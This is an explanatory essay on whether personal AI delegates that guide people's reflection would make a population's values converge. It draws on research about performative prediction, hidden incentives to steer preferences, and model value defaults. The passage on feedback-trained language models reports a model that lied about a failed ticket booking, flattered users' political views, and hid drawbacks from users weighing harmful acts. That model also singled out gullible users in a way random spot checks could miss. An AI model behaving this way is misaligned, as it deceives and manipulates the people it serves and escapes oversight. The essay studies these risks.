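# Whether personal AI delegates that guide human reflection would make a population's values converge

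## Delegates, guided reflection and what convergence means

A personal AI delegate is a software agent that acts for one person, its principal, according to a model of what that person wants or would want. Lawyers and relatives have long acted for people in a similar way, but a delegate can draw on years of its principal's own conversations, and a single company's model may run millions of delegates at once. If each delegate moves its principal slightly toward conclusions that are easy to predict, or that the underlying model tends to produce, a population's values may shift or grow more alike, even though a reader would find nothing wrong with any one conversation. People disagree about how likely this is and whether it would be bad.

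Suppose Ruth has an offer of a better-paid job in another city. Her parents are getting old and her sister lives two streets away. Over six years she has told her delegate a lot about all three of them, and at least as much about how bored she is at work. She asks the delegate what she should do.

### Three things Ruth might be asking for

She might only want the delegate to carry out a wish she has stated. If she types "write to them and accept", the delegate writes the letter, and she can check it against her instruction. But people have competing wishes, and an instruction expresses whichever is strongest at the time. In a whitepaper summarized by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Michael Schrage, a lecturer at MIT's business school, describes a finance chief who is at work at midnight with seventeen open decisions and wants them gone. An agent that obeys the order to clear the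 queue satisfies the tired chief's wish to be finished at the expense of the same person's wish to challenge assumptions and keep options open.

Or she might want a prediction of her reflective wishes, meaning what she would want after thinking longer, knowing more and hearing the best arguments. This is much harder, since it concerns a Ruth who does not exist yet. It needs an idealization, which is a procedure, real or imagined, that takes a person from present values to reflective wishes. Ruth could spend two weeks in the new city, talk to people who left their families and later came back, or study the medical outlook for her parents and the likely course of her salary and then think alone for a month. These procedures may well lead to different wishes, and six years of conversations do not settle which procedure should count.

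Philosophers who write about changing preferences give some reason to think the difficulty is fundamental. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) draws on two of them, L. A. Paul and Richard Pettigrew. Paul argues that certain experiences transform both what a person knows and who that person is. If moving away from one's family is such an experience, Ruth will be best placed to judge the move only after she has made it. Pettigrew proposes that a rational choice should weigh together the values of a person's past, present and anticipated future selves. The delegate could do that calculation, but somebody would still have to set the weights.

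Finally, Ruth might want help with the thinking itself. In guided reflection, the delegate chooses some of the questions, arguments or framings that the principal encounters. It could ask what she expects to regret at seventy, or what the extra money would let her do for her parents. Both questions are reasonable, and a good friend might ask either, but the delegate, unlike the friend, has also forecast her answer.

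When one delegate both predicts and guides, its guidance can make its predictions come true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a delegate has two reasonable sets of questions for people like Ruth. Of every 100 people, 80 take the job after working through questions about ambition and boredom, and 30 take it after questions about parents and siblings. If a coin toss decides which set each person gets, 55 in 100 accept, so a delegate that predicts beforehand that everyone will accept is right 55 times. If it always uses the questions about ambition and boredom, the same prediction is right 80 times. Its accuracy rises because its questions lead more people to accept, even though it has learned nothing more about anyone.

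This is called performative prediction, which means prediction that changes the thing it predicts. It can happen without anyone intending harm. In the example, a developer who rewards a delegate for accurate forecasts would be rewarding it for using the first set, whether or not the developer noticed. Tomašev and colleagues, citing earlier work by David Krueger and others, raise the possibility that AI agents acquire hidden incentives to change people's preferences to make them more predictable. They present this as a risk that follows from how such systems learn, but they report no case of it.

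Ruth can't easily detect the effect. She took the job after answering questions she thought were fair, and she may sincerely endorse that decision, but she might equally have endorsed staying after other questions. Only comparing groups of similar people who were asked different questions would show how the choice of questions affected their decisions.

### Four people on a scale

In a simple example, four people have the same job offer, and each has a delegate. Each person is scored from 0 to 10 on the weight they give to family ties when these conflict with a career. A score of 0 means they always choose the career, and 10 means they always choose family. They start at 2, 4, 6 and 8, so their mean is 5. Their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 5.

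| Outcome | Positions | Mean | Variance | Variance left after one yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Directional drift | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Homogenization | 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Polarization | 1, 1, 9, 9 | 5 | 16 | 0 |
| Anchoring | 2, 4, 6, 8, despite good reasons to move | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Directional drift is a shift of the average in one direction, whatever happens to the spread. In the table's example of drift, all four people come to care a little more about family but disagree exactly as much as before. Homogenization is a fall in the spread of values across people, whatever happens to the average. "Convergence" should mean homogenization in this debate, although writers sometimes use the word for drift as well. A survey would need to track both the average and the spread to detect both changes in the table. Drift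 and homogenization can also happen together. If the four people ended at 6, 6.5, 7.5 and 8, the mean would have risen to 7 and the variance fallen to about 0.6.

Polarization is movement away from the middle into opposed camps. Here it more than triples the variance, but it also shows that people can be predictable without being alike. The last column of the table supposes that a delegate may ask only whether a person is above or below the group's average, and must then guess the person's position. Its best guess is the average of that half. With the starting group, it guesses 3 or 7 and misses everyone by one point. With the homogenized group, it guesses 4 or 6 and misses by half a point. With the polarized group, it guesses 1 or 9 and is right every time, so the four people who differ most are the easiest to predict. An argument that delegates will favor predictable principals therefore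 does not by itself show that they will favor similar ones.

Anchoring means keeping a person near their past values by treating a record of those values as the target. Its numbers in the table match the starting row, so anchoring can be detected only by comparison with an estimate of how people's values would otherwise have changed. Schrage objects to this outcome, arguing that an agent perfectly fitted to someone's past wishes can lock them into being who they were.

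Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, describe the mechanism with equations simple enough to work through by hand. They track the user's current values and the assistant's record of those values separately. At each step, the record moves a fixed fraction of the way toward the user's values, and the assistant's influence moves the user's values a fixed fraction of the way toward the record. Both fractions are one tenth by default.

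When the mother of the person at 4 falls ill, the person comes to think that 7 is right, but the record still stands at 4. One step later, this mechanism has pulled the person back to 6.7 and raised the record to 4.3. If nothing else acts on either, they meet at 5.5, and half of the person's change of mind is lost. If the record updated three times as fast, they would meet at 6.25, which preserves three quarters of the change. The full model also includes the influence of other people and feedback from changed circumstances, and either can move the person forward again. The figures above assume that assistants affect people in this way, which is a hypothesis the arithmetic cannot test.

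Using a single scale simplifies a great deal, because a population could homogenize on some values while it polarized on others. In their simulations, Tomašev and colleagues give each user sixty value dimensions, forty for the whole society and twenty for a local community. The variance also doesn't show why people moved. It can be 1.25 whether the four people drew closer because each met a sound argument or because their delegates all asked the same slanted questions.

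### What exists in late 2026

No delegate like Ruth's is in mass use. Several of its parts are on sale, though mostly in separate products.

Memory is the most ordinary of them. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), the company's assistant Claude switched on July 10, 2026 from a daily summary to individual, categorized memory entries, which it reads and updates during conversations. Such a memory gives an assistant a running record of what its user has said, which is much less than a model of what they would want on reflection.

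Agents that act for one person are more recent. OpenAI introduced its own, called dots, on September 29, 2026. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*, they run around the clock on their own cloud computers, carry context from one channel to another and learn from the user's feedback. OpenAI claims that a dot delivers work in the user's own manner, sometimes before the user has thought to ask for it, which implies that it can predict unstated wishes, at least about how to do a job. When a dot has no assigned task, it does background research through connected apps, and in that mode OpenAI lets it read but not send messages or change anything. Rival products include Microsoft's Autopilot and Meta's Muse, whose app reached about 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks, as estimated by the market research firm Sensor Tower.

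The potential audience is far larger. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT as a whole. Dots were at first open only to subscribers on the Pro plan and some business plans. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), citing Business Insider, reports that dots had reached the $20-a-month Plus plan by December 2 and that more than 100 million people now pay for ChatGPT. Neither figure shows how many people let a dot run their affairs, and those who do still confirm every payment it makes through OpenAI's wallet service.

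Researchers have also built preference agents, which try to predict a person's choices from interviews or earlier answers. So far, these agents have been used only in studies.

The nearest thing to guided reflection in a consumer product is a feature that Anthropic released in beta on July 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) describes a dashboard that summarizes the topics, kinds of task and times of day of a user's chats over the past one, three, six or twelve months. It works only for users who have memory turned on. It also occasionally shows the user a question, such as what they would want to keep doing themselves even if Claude were faster at it, and offers to talk the answer through with Claude. Axios' *Anthropic's Reflection* (2026) notes the oddity of Claude helping people decide when not to use Claude.

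By the definition above this is guided reflection, since the product chooses the question and then takes part in the discussion. But it covers only how someone uses an assistant, and would not touch on Ruth's parents unless she brought them up. Anthropic also states that the information and insights in a reflection stay there and are not used for anything else. If so, the feature does not combine the steps that made Ruth's case troubling, where one system forecasts her conclusion, picks the questions that lead up to it, and acts on the result. Schrage compares the feature with his own theoretical proposal, "Reflective Escrow", which would hold back an agent's proposed decision and the reasoning behind it until a person had reviewed both. For now the evidence on delegates has to come from chat assistants, simulations and argument.

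There are four competing views of how delegates would affect people's values. The first is that delegates will make people predictable and then alike. The second is that the model default, the value judgment a model gives when no information about the user points to a different one, will become everyone's ideal. The third is that well-built delegates will keep people different, and the fourth is that convergence through reflection would be progress. These views differ on three questions: whether influence on individuals adds up across a population, whether today's evidence shows values moving and converging, and whether such a shift could become value lock-in, in which a narrow range of values persists for a very long time and is hard to leave.

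## The view that delegates will make people predictable, then alike

An assistant that acts for someone has to guess what they want, because nobody can spell out their wishes for every situation in advance. In *Risks from causing illegitimate value change* (2023), the AI safety researcher Nora Ammann argues that because an assistant performs better when it guesses correctly, one that can also influence its user's wants will perform better if those wants become easier to guess. A few simple wants are easier to guess than many subtle ones. Her example is an assistant that narrows someone's taste in food to burgers and fries, so that they no longer try unfamiliar dishes.

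Ammann regards the narrowing as an unintended side effect of how predictive systems work, and she expects commercial incentives to strengthen it. A recommendation platform earns more from advertising when it can predict what people will watch, so its owner has a reason to keep whichever version of the system makes them predictable.

The argument assumes that people's values can change. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence for this from psychology and economics. People are more likely to favor a medical treatment when a doctor describes it by its survival rate than by its death rate. After choosing between two options, they often come to value the one they chose more and the other less, most often when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. These findings are about human choice in general, and most predate AI assistants, but they make it hard to maintain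 that a delegate could only discover what Ruth wants and not change it.

### Legitimate change and value collapse

Ammann judges a change in someone's values by how it came about. She considers it illegitimate when something seriously impedes the person's ability to direct the process or correct its course. In her examples, three people come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening to jazz and going to concerts, and could give up at any time. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Finley watches the jazz videos that a recommender system keeps suggesting and becomes obsessed within a few weeks. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate. She leaves Finley's case open because Finley did little to direct the process but faced nothing like the cult's coercion.

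Ruth's guided reflection would be hard to classify too. She asked for help and can end the conversation at any time, as Daniel could, but she would struggle to correct her course without knowing which questions the delegate had skipped. The test also doesn't measure whether people end up alike, since a million people could come to love jazz the way Daniel did and every one of those changes would pass.

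Ammann also worries that some good changes in people's values will never happen. She draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse. What people value guides what they notice. Once they put a value into explicit terms, such as a grade point average for learning, they pay more attention to what the number measures and less to what it leaves out, including curiosity and wisdom. They then miss the evidence that the number is a poor summary, so they never revise it. Ammann imagines a man, George, asking an AI assistant what hobby to take up. If the assistant works from a fixed list of George's values, it will find hobbies that suit the list, and George is less likely to discover something he didn't know he could care about.

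*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a related process. It opens with a couple on a long-planned holiday in Europe who would not go to the opera because it involved too few steps for their Fitbits. Step counts make people more alike because everyone who wears the device gets the same measure. A delegate's record, however, summarizes the values of one person, so Ruth's and George's delegates could simplify their values severely and still leave them with two quite different short lists. Value collapse therefore supports the claim that people will become simpler, but whether they also become more alike depends on whether their delegates simplify their values in the same terms.

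### How a forecast changes what it forecasts

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, supply the mathematics that Ammann's argument draws on. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that fix what it predicts. Standard machine learning assumes that the model's data come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model and write it as D(θ), meaning the people and outcomes that one finds after putting model θ to use. The model's performative risk is its average loss on those people:

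PR(θ) = E[loss(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

θ appears twice here, so there are two ways to lower the risk. A developer can choose a θ that forecasts the existing people better, or one that produces people who are easier to forecast. The formula gives equal credit for both. One of their examples is a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely and the bank's forecast more accurate.

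Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin as their worked example, and the same reasoning applies to people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a population contains equally many adventurous and cautious people. Without any forecast, 70% of the adventurous and 30% of the cautious accept a job in another city. A forecast moves a group's acceptance rate from this baseline by a fifth of the forecast's distance from 50%, upward if the forecast is above 50% and downward if it is below. A developer who observes these people will first forecast 70% for the adventurous, which raises their acceptance to 74%. The developer then retrains the model to forecast 74%, and acceptance rises to 74.8%. The process settles at 75%, where the forecast matches behavior and retraining no longer changes the model. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

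More extreme forecasts would score better still. At the performative optimum, the model forecasts 83% for the adventurous and 17% for the cautious, and their actual rates become about 77% and 23%. The forecasts are too extreme, but the average squared error falls slightly, from 0.1875 to 0.183, because people's greater predictability lowers the error by more than the exaggeration raises it.

Most of the movement in this example, from 70% to 75%, comes from routine retraining in which nobody tries to influence anyone. Only the last two points or so come from exploiting the influence. The gap between the two groups has also grown from 40 percentage points to about 53, so the population is less alike than before even though everyone is easier to predict.

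*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field as a search for algorithms whose models work well on the distribution those models induce. By that standard, a delegate that left its principals with simpler wants could count as a complete success.

How much a company can gain in this way depends on how far it can move people. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) defines a company's performative power as the largest average change it could cause in a population with a single action. Suppose a company can change the questions its delegates ask, and the change with the largest effect would shift the weight people give to family ties by an average of 0.4 points. The company's performative power on that scale is then 0.4.

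They use the measure to separate learning from steering. A firm that learns fits its model to data it already has (ex-ante optimization). A firm that steers also accounts for how its model will change people (ex-post optimization). They prove that steering can lower the firm's risk by at most 4 × L × P compared with learning, where P is the firm's performative power and L measures how sharply its loss responds to a change in the data. A firm with almost no power over people can therefore gain almost nothing by steering them.

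In their market model, power is greatest when a single firm can tailor its decisions to each user. It falls when people have good alternatives, and it disappears when two firms compete with services that are perfect substitutes. A delegate with six years of Ruth's conversations seems close to the high-power end, because it is highly personal and she couldn't easily replace it. But the model describes people who alter their own features to win a favorable decision, like video makers who adapt their videos to a ranking system, not people who change their minds during a conversation. Its results on competition are therefore only a rough guide to delegates. The measure also tracks behavior, and Ammann acknowledges that a shift in what people do on a platform may come only partly from a shift in what they value.

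### Whether a delegate would learn to steer

Suppose a developer scores a delegate by the share of its forecasts that principals later confirm. The delegate could guide Ruth, one of these principals, toward a common conclusion, such as that people should put their career first while they are young, which 90% of people confirm after working through the relevant questions. Or it could guide her toward a more personal conclusion, such as that she should stay near her parents and retrain as a nurse, which 60% of people in comparable positions would confirm. Across 100 principals, guiding everyone toward the common conclusion would produce 90 confirmations, compared with 60 for personal conclusions, and would leave 90 people holding the same view.

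The incentive toward common conclusions depends on the scoring rule, and a developer could choose a different one. For example, the developer could give credit only for forecasting better than a stranger who knows nothing about Ruth. The stranger would also be right 90% of the time after guidance toward the common conclusion, but perhaps only 20% of the time after the personal guidance. Under this rule, the common conclusion would earn nothing and the personal one would earn 40 points per hundred.

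Whether a delegate makes people more predictable also depends on how its developer trains it, as *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows with a small test. A learner has to predict two numbers that vary randomly around zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes trivial to predict. The learner can therefore accept a worse forecast now to make later numbers easier to predict. The paper calls this incentive hidden when a learner behaves as though it did not exist.

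Ordinary learning algorithms almost never acted on the incentive. This changed when Krueger and colleagues added an outer layer of training, which ran many learners side by side and regularly replaced the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. With large groups, the learners often did act on the incentive. The outer layer copied whichever learners were doing well, and some were doing well because their own earlier forecasts had created easier conditions. The goal was accurate prediction throughout, so a developer could reveal the incentive by changing the training method, without intending to influence anyone.

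Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service whose users' interests could change. The outer layer made predictions more accurate and made users' interests drift faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the simulated audience usually consisted of a single type of user. This resembles the outcome the first view predicts, though the researchers stress that they built the shift into the simulation. Showing an article always increased interest in its topic, and users with little interest in the top article became less likely to return. The audience became uniform in large part because other kinds of users had stopped using the service. People who give up a delegate keep their values, so a uniform user base would not imply a uniform population.

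Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from the changes it had caused. This remedy worked in the small tests but failed in the news simulation. They do not propose rewarding systems for keeping preferences fixed, since people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence.

### Carroll's objection

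Micah Carroll, in a comment under Ammann's post, disputes the claim that AI systems will try to make people more predictable. He points out that most recommender systems optimize a single step. They select the item a person is most likely to engage with right now, which may be clickbait even if it makes the person harder to predict next week. A system that plans ahead might favor unpredictable people. For example, an assistant that its developer rewards for satisfying users would do better with someone who wants something different every day but is delighted with whatever it brings than with someone of fixed and exacting tastes.

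Carroll distinguishes accidental influence from incentivized influence. Influence is accidental when a technology changes people without any plan to do so, as television changed how people consumed information. He thinks the homogenizing effects of recommender systems have mostly been accidental. Influence is incentivized when optimizing a system produces a plan to change people because changing them helps meet the system's objective. He expects incentivized influence from systems trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's behavior to increase its total reward over many steps. People are part of such a system's environment, so changing them is one way to increase its reward.

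For this reason he considers performative power a misleading lens. It looks only one step ahead, and it suggests that the trouble lies with firms that choose to steer people for profit. A completely benevolent firm would still have to specify which changes in a person's values are legitimate, and any mistake in the specification would leave something for the system to exploit. (As a partial remedy, he proposes judging a system's actions by the values the person would have had without it.)

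Ammann concedes most of this in her reply. She agrees that current recommender systems are short-sighted, and says that the pressure toward predictability comes from performative prediction together with the economic setting in which companies use it. But she adds that this depends on what one counts as the optimizer. A recommender may not plan how to change people, while the company that runs it tests many versions and keeps the profitable ones. She also describes a future in which an economy run largely by AI systems steers people even though no single system does. She is not much reassured by the idea that the pressure comes from the economy, because she doubts that anyone can keep AI models out of it.

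Carroll's criticism does narrow the first view. Predictable people help a system only if its score rewards accurate prediction, or if a company profits from accurate prediction and selects for it. OpenAI's dots, for instance, learn from user feedback, which measures approval. What a delegate's developer rewards is a factual question, and the answer may differ between products.

Experiments on language models support Carroll's account of incentivized influence, at least in simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. The model learned to claim that it had bought a ticket when the booking tool had failed. It also learned to leave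 out the drawbacks when users were wondering whether to try something harmful, and more of those users went ahead.

In simulated therapy conversations, only some users were easy to exploit, and these were described as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from the description and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else sound advice. Someone who checked a random sample of its conversations could easily have missed the problem. Adding safety data during training did little to prevent the behavior, and using another model to filter out bad conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

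However, the users were also language models, and the conversations lasted one or two exchanges, so the experiments cannot show whether a person's values would change. They also give little reason to think that people will become alike. In the political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever opinion each user seemed to hold, however extreme. If such flattery changes anyone, it will more likely strengthen people's opposing opinions than make them more alike.

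### From predictable to alike

Ammann writes that pressure to make behavior predictable often amounts to pressure toward simplification, homogenization or polarization. She does not claim that predictability always leads to sameness. Her precedent for homogenization is popularity bias, the tendency of recommender systems to favor items that are already popular. Citing studies from 2007 to 2022, she reports that this bias reduces the variety of content they recommend. That finding concerns what platforms show people, and people who watch the same videos can still disagree widely. Carroll accepts that homogenization often occurs in practice, even when a system optimizes only for immediate engagement, but considers it a side effect.

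Delegates that only try to forecast accurately might make people more alike as a side effect. The following example is not from a published study. Suppose each person has a score on one value, and the scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each delegate has evidence about its principal's score that is right on average but contains random error, also with a variance of 1. Suppose the evidence puts someone at 2. Extreme readings tend to be partly due to error, and when errors vary as much as people do, the most accurate forecast is 1, halfway between the evidence and the population mean. If people then move halfway from their present score to their delegate's forecast, someone whose true score is 2, and whose evidence is exactly right, moves to 1.5.

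One such round reduces the variance across the population from 1 to 0.625. If the delegates then collect fresh evidence and account for the narrower population, a second round reduces it to about 0.34. Each round removes a larger share of the variance than the last because the average becomes a better guide to each person as people grow more alike, so an accurate forecaster relies on it more. In general, if the variance is V and the error variance is N, one round leaves a variance of V × (1/4 + 3/4 × V/(V + N)).

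| Rounds | Variance left, error variance 1 | Variance left, error variance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| 10 | below 0.001 | 0.35 |

The effect is much weaker when delegates know each person better. When the error variance is only 0.1, one round leaves 0.93, and ten rounds have about the same effect as two did before. A delegate that knew its principal perfectly would forecast the person's actual value and cause no change. This counts against the simplest version of the first view, since a more capable delegate that knows its principal well would homogenize people less than a crude one. The result is less reassuring for reflective wishes, because a delegate could know everything Ruth has ever said and still be very uncertain about what she would want on reflection.

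The mean stays at 0 throughout, so values become more alike without drifting in any direction. No delegate gains anything by changing its principal, so Carroll's objection about incentives doesn't apply. The weak point is the assumption that people move toward the forecast, especially as far as halfway. If they moved only a hundredth of the way, one round would remove about 1% of the variance, and ordinary life could easily restore that much before the next round. Some people might also resent the forecast and move away from it.

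If people's values fell into two clusters instead of one, an accurate forecast would usually lean toward the cluster a person seemed to belong to. People would then become more alike within each cluster, while the two clusters stayed well apart.

The effect would probably also vary by question. Kanwal and Tran's evidence suggests that people are easiest to move where their preferences are weak or uncertain, and a delegate is likely to have the least evidence about those preferences. Ruth has talked about her boredom at work for six years, so her delegate can forecast her views on it closely, and she is unlikely to give them up. But she may never have said how much she thinks she owes to strangers or future generations. On such questions, the forecast would depend almost entirely on the delegate's assumptions about people in general, which could come from the population average or the underlying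 model's default.

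## The view that one set of model values becomes everyone's ideal

According to the second view, Ruth's delegate will answer with its model's default when her record leaves a question open, such as what she owes to strangers. Millions of other people have gaps in their records too. If one company's model fills them all in the same way, people who follow their delegates will move toward the same values, even if nobody rewards the delegates for making anyone predictable.

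The four people with the job offer initially gave family ties weights of 2, 4, 6 and 8. Suppose each delegate estimates its principal's reflective wishes as halfway between the record and a model default of 3. The four estimates are then 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5. The mean falls from 5 to 4 and the variance from 5 to 1.25. A default can therefore cause directional drift as well as homogenization, whereas a pull toward the population average only narrows the spread.

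Now suppose the people at 2 and 6 use this company's delegates, while those at 4 and 8 use a rival's, whose model default is 7. The estimates become 2.5, 5.5, 4.5 and 7.5, with a mean of 5 and a variance of 3.25. Different defaults preserve much more of the disagreement, so convergence depends heavily on whether companies' models share them. In either case, people's values change only if they come to accept their delegates' estimates.

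### Why idealization leaves more room for the default

When a delegate copies stated preferences, its principal can see its mistakes. If it declines a dinner that Ruth wanted to attend, she can correct it and improve its record of her preferences. A prediction of what she would want after reflection is harder to correct. If the delegate predicts that a month of careful thought would make her care less about living near her parents, her objection today doesn't refute it, because reflection is supposed to change what she thinks.

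Idealization also requires judgments that Ruth's record doesn't settle, such as whether to remove her boredom at work as a distortion or respect it as a reason. The model has to use its own judgment for each one. In the example with a single default of 3, if the weight on the record fell from a half to a quarter, the variance of the estimates would fall from 1.25 to about 0.3.

### Simulated votes on US policy

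Fulay, Zhu and colleagues measured this effect in simulated votes in *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), published in its final version at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026. The terms come from an old dispute about political representatives. A delegate votes as the constituents would, while a trustee follows his own judgment, as Edmund Burke argued in 1774 that representatives should. A personal AI delegate like Ruth's could play either role, so "mirror" is a clearer name for the first.

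GPT-4o wrote biographies of one hundred imaginary Americans. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku then voted on two sets of proposals. The first set covered topics on which experts largely agree, which were carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, water fluoridation and vaccination. The second covered contested matters such as the minimum wage, immigration and abortion. Each proposal also had a version reworded so that "yes" meant the opposite, to check whether the wording affected the votes.

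Each model first produced a verdict on every proposal without a biography, and these verdicts were its model default. As a mirror, it read a biography and predicted that person's vote. As a trustee, it estimated from 0 to 100 how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for the person, and a formula turned these estimates into a vote.

Fulay and colleagues used two formulas. In the first, the model estimates a utility u for each of six five-year periods, and the total for each option is

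U(α) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

where α lies between 0 and 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "yes" scores 40 in the first period and 60 in each later one, while "no" scores 60 and then 50. If α is 1, every period counts equally and "yes" wins by 340 to 310. If α is 0.5, later periods count for less and "no" wins by about 108 to 98. In the second formula, the model gives one short-term and one long-term estimate, and the total is α × short + (1 − α) × long. Here α works the other way round, so a high value favors the short term.

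On contested proposals, trustees that heavily weighted the long term agreed with the model default more often than mirrors did. The table shows the share of votes that matched the default, with the rows for voter groups averaged over the four models.

| | Mirror | Long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
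| Democratic profiles | 92% | 86% |
| Independent profiles | 78% | 81% |
| Republican profiles | 19% | 62% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Most of the change came from Republican and low-income profiles. The gap between Democratic and Republican profiles shrank from 73 percentage points to 24, so the simulated voters became more alike as well as closer to the default. On universal healthcare, 63% to 65% of mirror votes matched the default, depending on the model, compared with 96% to 100% of trustee votes. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

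In 5 of the 40 combinations of model and contested proposal, however, trustees agreed with the default less often than mirrors did. For example, on whether race and gender should count in hiring and admissions, Claude Haiku agreed with its own default 57% of the time as a mirror and 26% as a trustee.

Each company's larger model moved further than its smaller one (20 points versus about 10 for the GPT models, and 15 versus 13 for the Claude models). Fulay and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at representing different voters and may also have stronger biases. This is weak evidence about current models, because it comes from only two models per company, all now superseded.

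On the five topics with expert agreement, every model's default matched the experts, so moving toward the default usually meant moving toward expert opinion. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. GPT-4o mini did slightly worse as a trustee on these topics, mainly because its answers on genetically modified food and tariffs changed with the phrasing.

A defender of trustees could argue that the contested votes improved too. A low-income voter who opposes a public pension might be better off over thirty years with one, and might support it after learning more. The experiment cannot settle this, because it has no independent measure of what is good for a voter on a contested question.

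These results are also hard to read as evidence about reflective wishes because the trustee estimates what would benefit a person, while people also vote on principle. Someone who opposes abortion on religious grounds may not expect to gain anything from stricter regulation. A trustee that adds up benefits to the voter leaves out such reasons, which may explain some of the shift among Republican profiles. Fulay and colleagues connect their trustee to Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of extrapolated volition, in which AI would serve something close to people's reflective wishes, but they tested only estimates of utility over time.

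The most important limitation is that the voters are simulated. A language model invented both the people and their preferences, so nobody can check whether the mirrors predicted them correctly or whether real people would accept a trustee's vote as their own. The experiment shows that models fill in people's interests in a similar way across very different biographies, but not that anyone's values change. A biography also leaves many more gaps to fill than six years of conversation would.

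### Whether different companies' models share defaults

The four models came from only two companies, and their defaults on contested proposals tended to be liberal. Models from three companies also leaned the same way as one another on dilemmas much like Ruth's. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums, such as whether to move to a city or stay in a small town. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, and the researchers grouped these 2,288 values under four headings: exploration and growth, achievement and impact, security and stability, and benevolence and connection. They then had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash choose one option in each dilemma.

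Chen and colleagues computed a winning rate for each value, which is how often a model chose it over another value in a dilemma, averaged across the other three values. In all three models, connection had the lowest winning rate, and growth had a significantly higher rate than both connection and security. Growth and achievement did not differ significantly. All three models favored security more often in the women's advice forum than in the careers forum. A delegate with these defaults would tend to fill the gaps in Ruth's record in favor of the job.

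The study did not compare the models with people, however, so most human advisers might favor growth as well. The posts are also a skewed sample, because people who ask strangers about a friendship are often unhappy in it, and leaving may be good advice for them. GPT-4o labeled the values and was also one of the models tested, although two of the researchers checked 800 of its labels and accepted 92%.

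Models may also share a default because most people share it. *Are We Aligned?* (2025) compares how models and people prioritize values that can conflict in the design of AI systems. The models consistently ranked safety above human autonomy and transparency, and most ranked privacy and fairness above performance. Their priorities correlated very strongly with those of AI practitioners and of a representative US sample. If defaults follow majority opinion, delegates would shift the average little but would still reduce the spread of values, mostly by moving people with minority views toward the majority.

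Some evidence suggests that models from different companies have different default values. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) counts the values that models express when two values conflict. Models from the same company generally had similar priorities. The Claude models, for example, consistently emphasized ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity. On some other values, models from the same company differed. The scenarios were selected because models disagreed on them, so the counts show that defaults can differ but not how often they do.

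A model's default values also depend on how one asks about them. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compares ten models' responses to abstract statements about values with their choices in concrete conflicts. In the conflicts, the models gave more weight to established practices, personal agency and the welfare of people close at hand, relative to more abstract concerns. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding, since a value can gain weight and still usually lose to competing values. But a questionnaire could therefore misidentify the default values a delegate would apply to Ruth's decision.

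### Whether models share values or only wording

Studies of open-ended answers have included many more models. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 on requests that have many good answers, such as writing a metaphor about time. Each model responded 50 times to each of 100 requests. The researchers compared the responses using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. For a single model, the average similarity between responses to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

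Jiang and colleagues also examined reward models, which score responses during training. The scores matched human ratings less closely when people disagreed about the responses or liked them about equally. A developer who trains on such scores could push a model toward one of several equally popular answers. Some of this drop is expected, though, because correlations tend to fall when the items differ little in quality.

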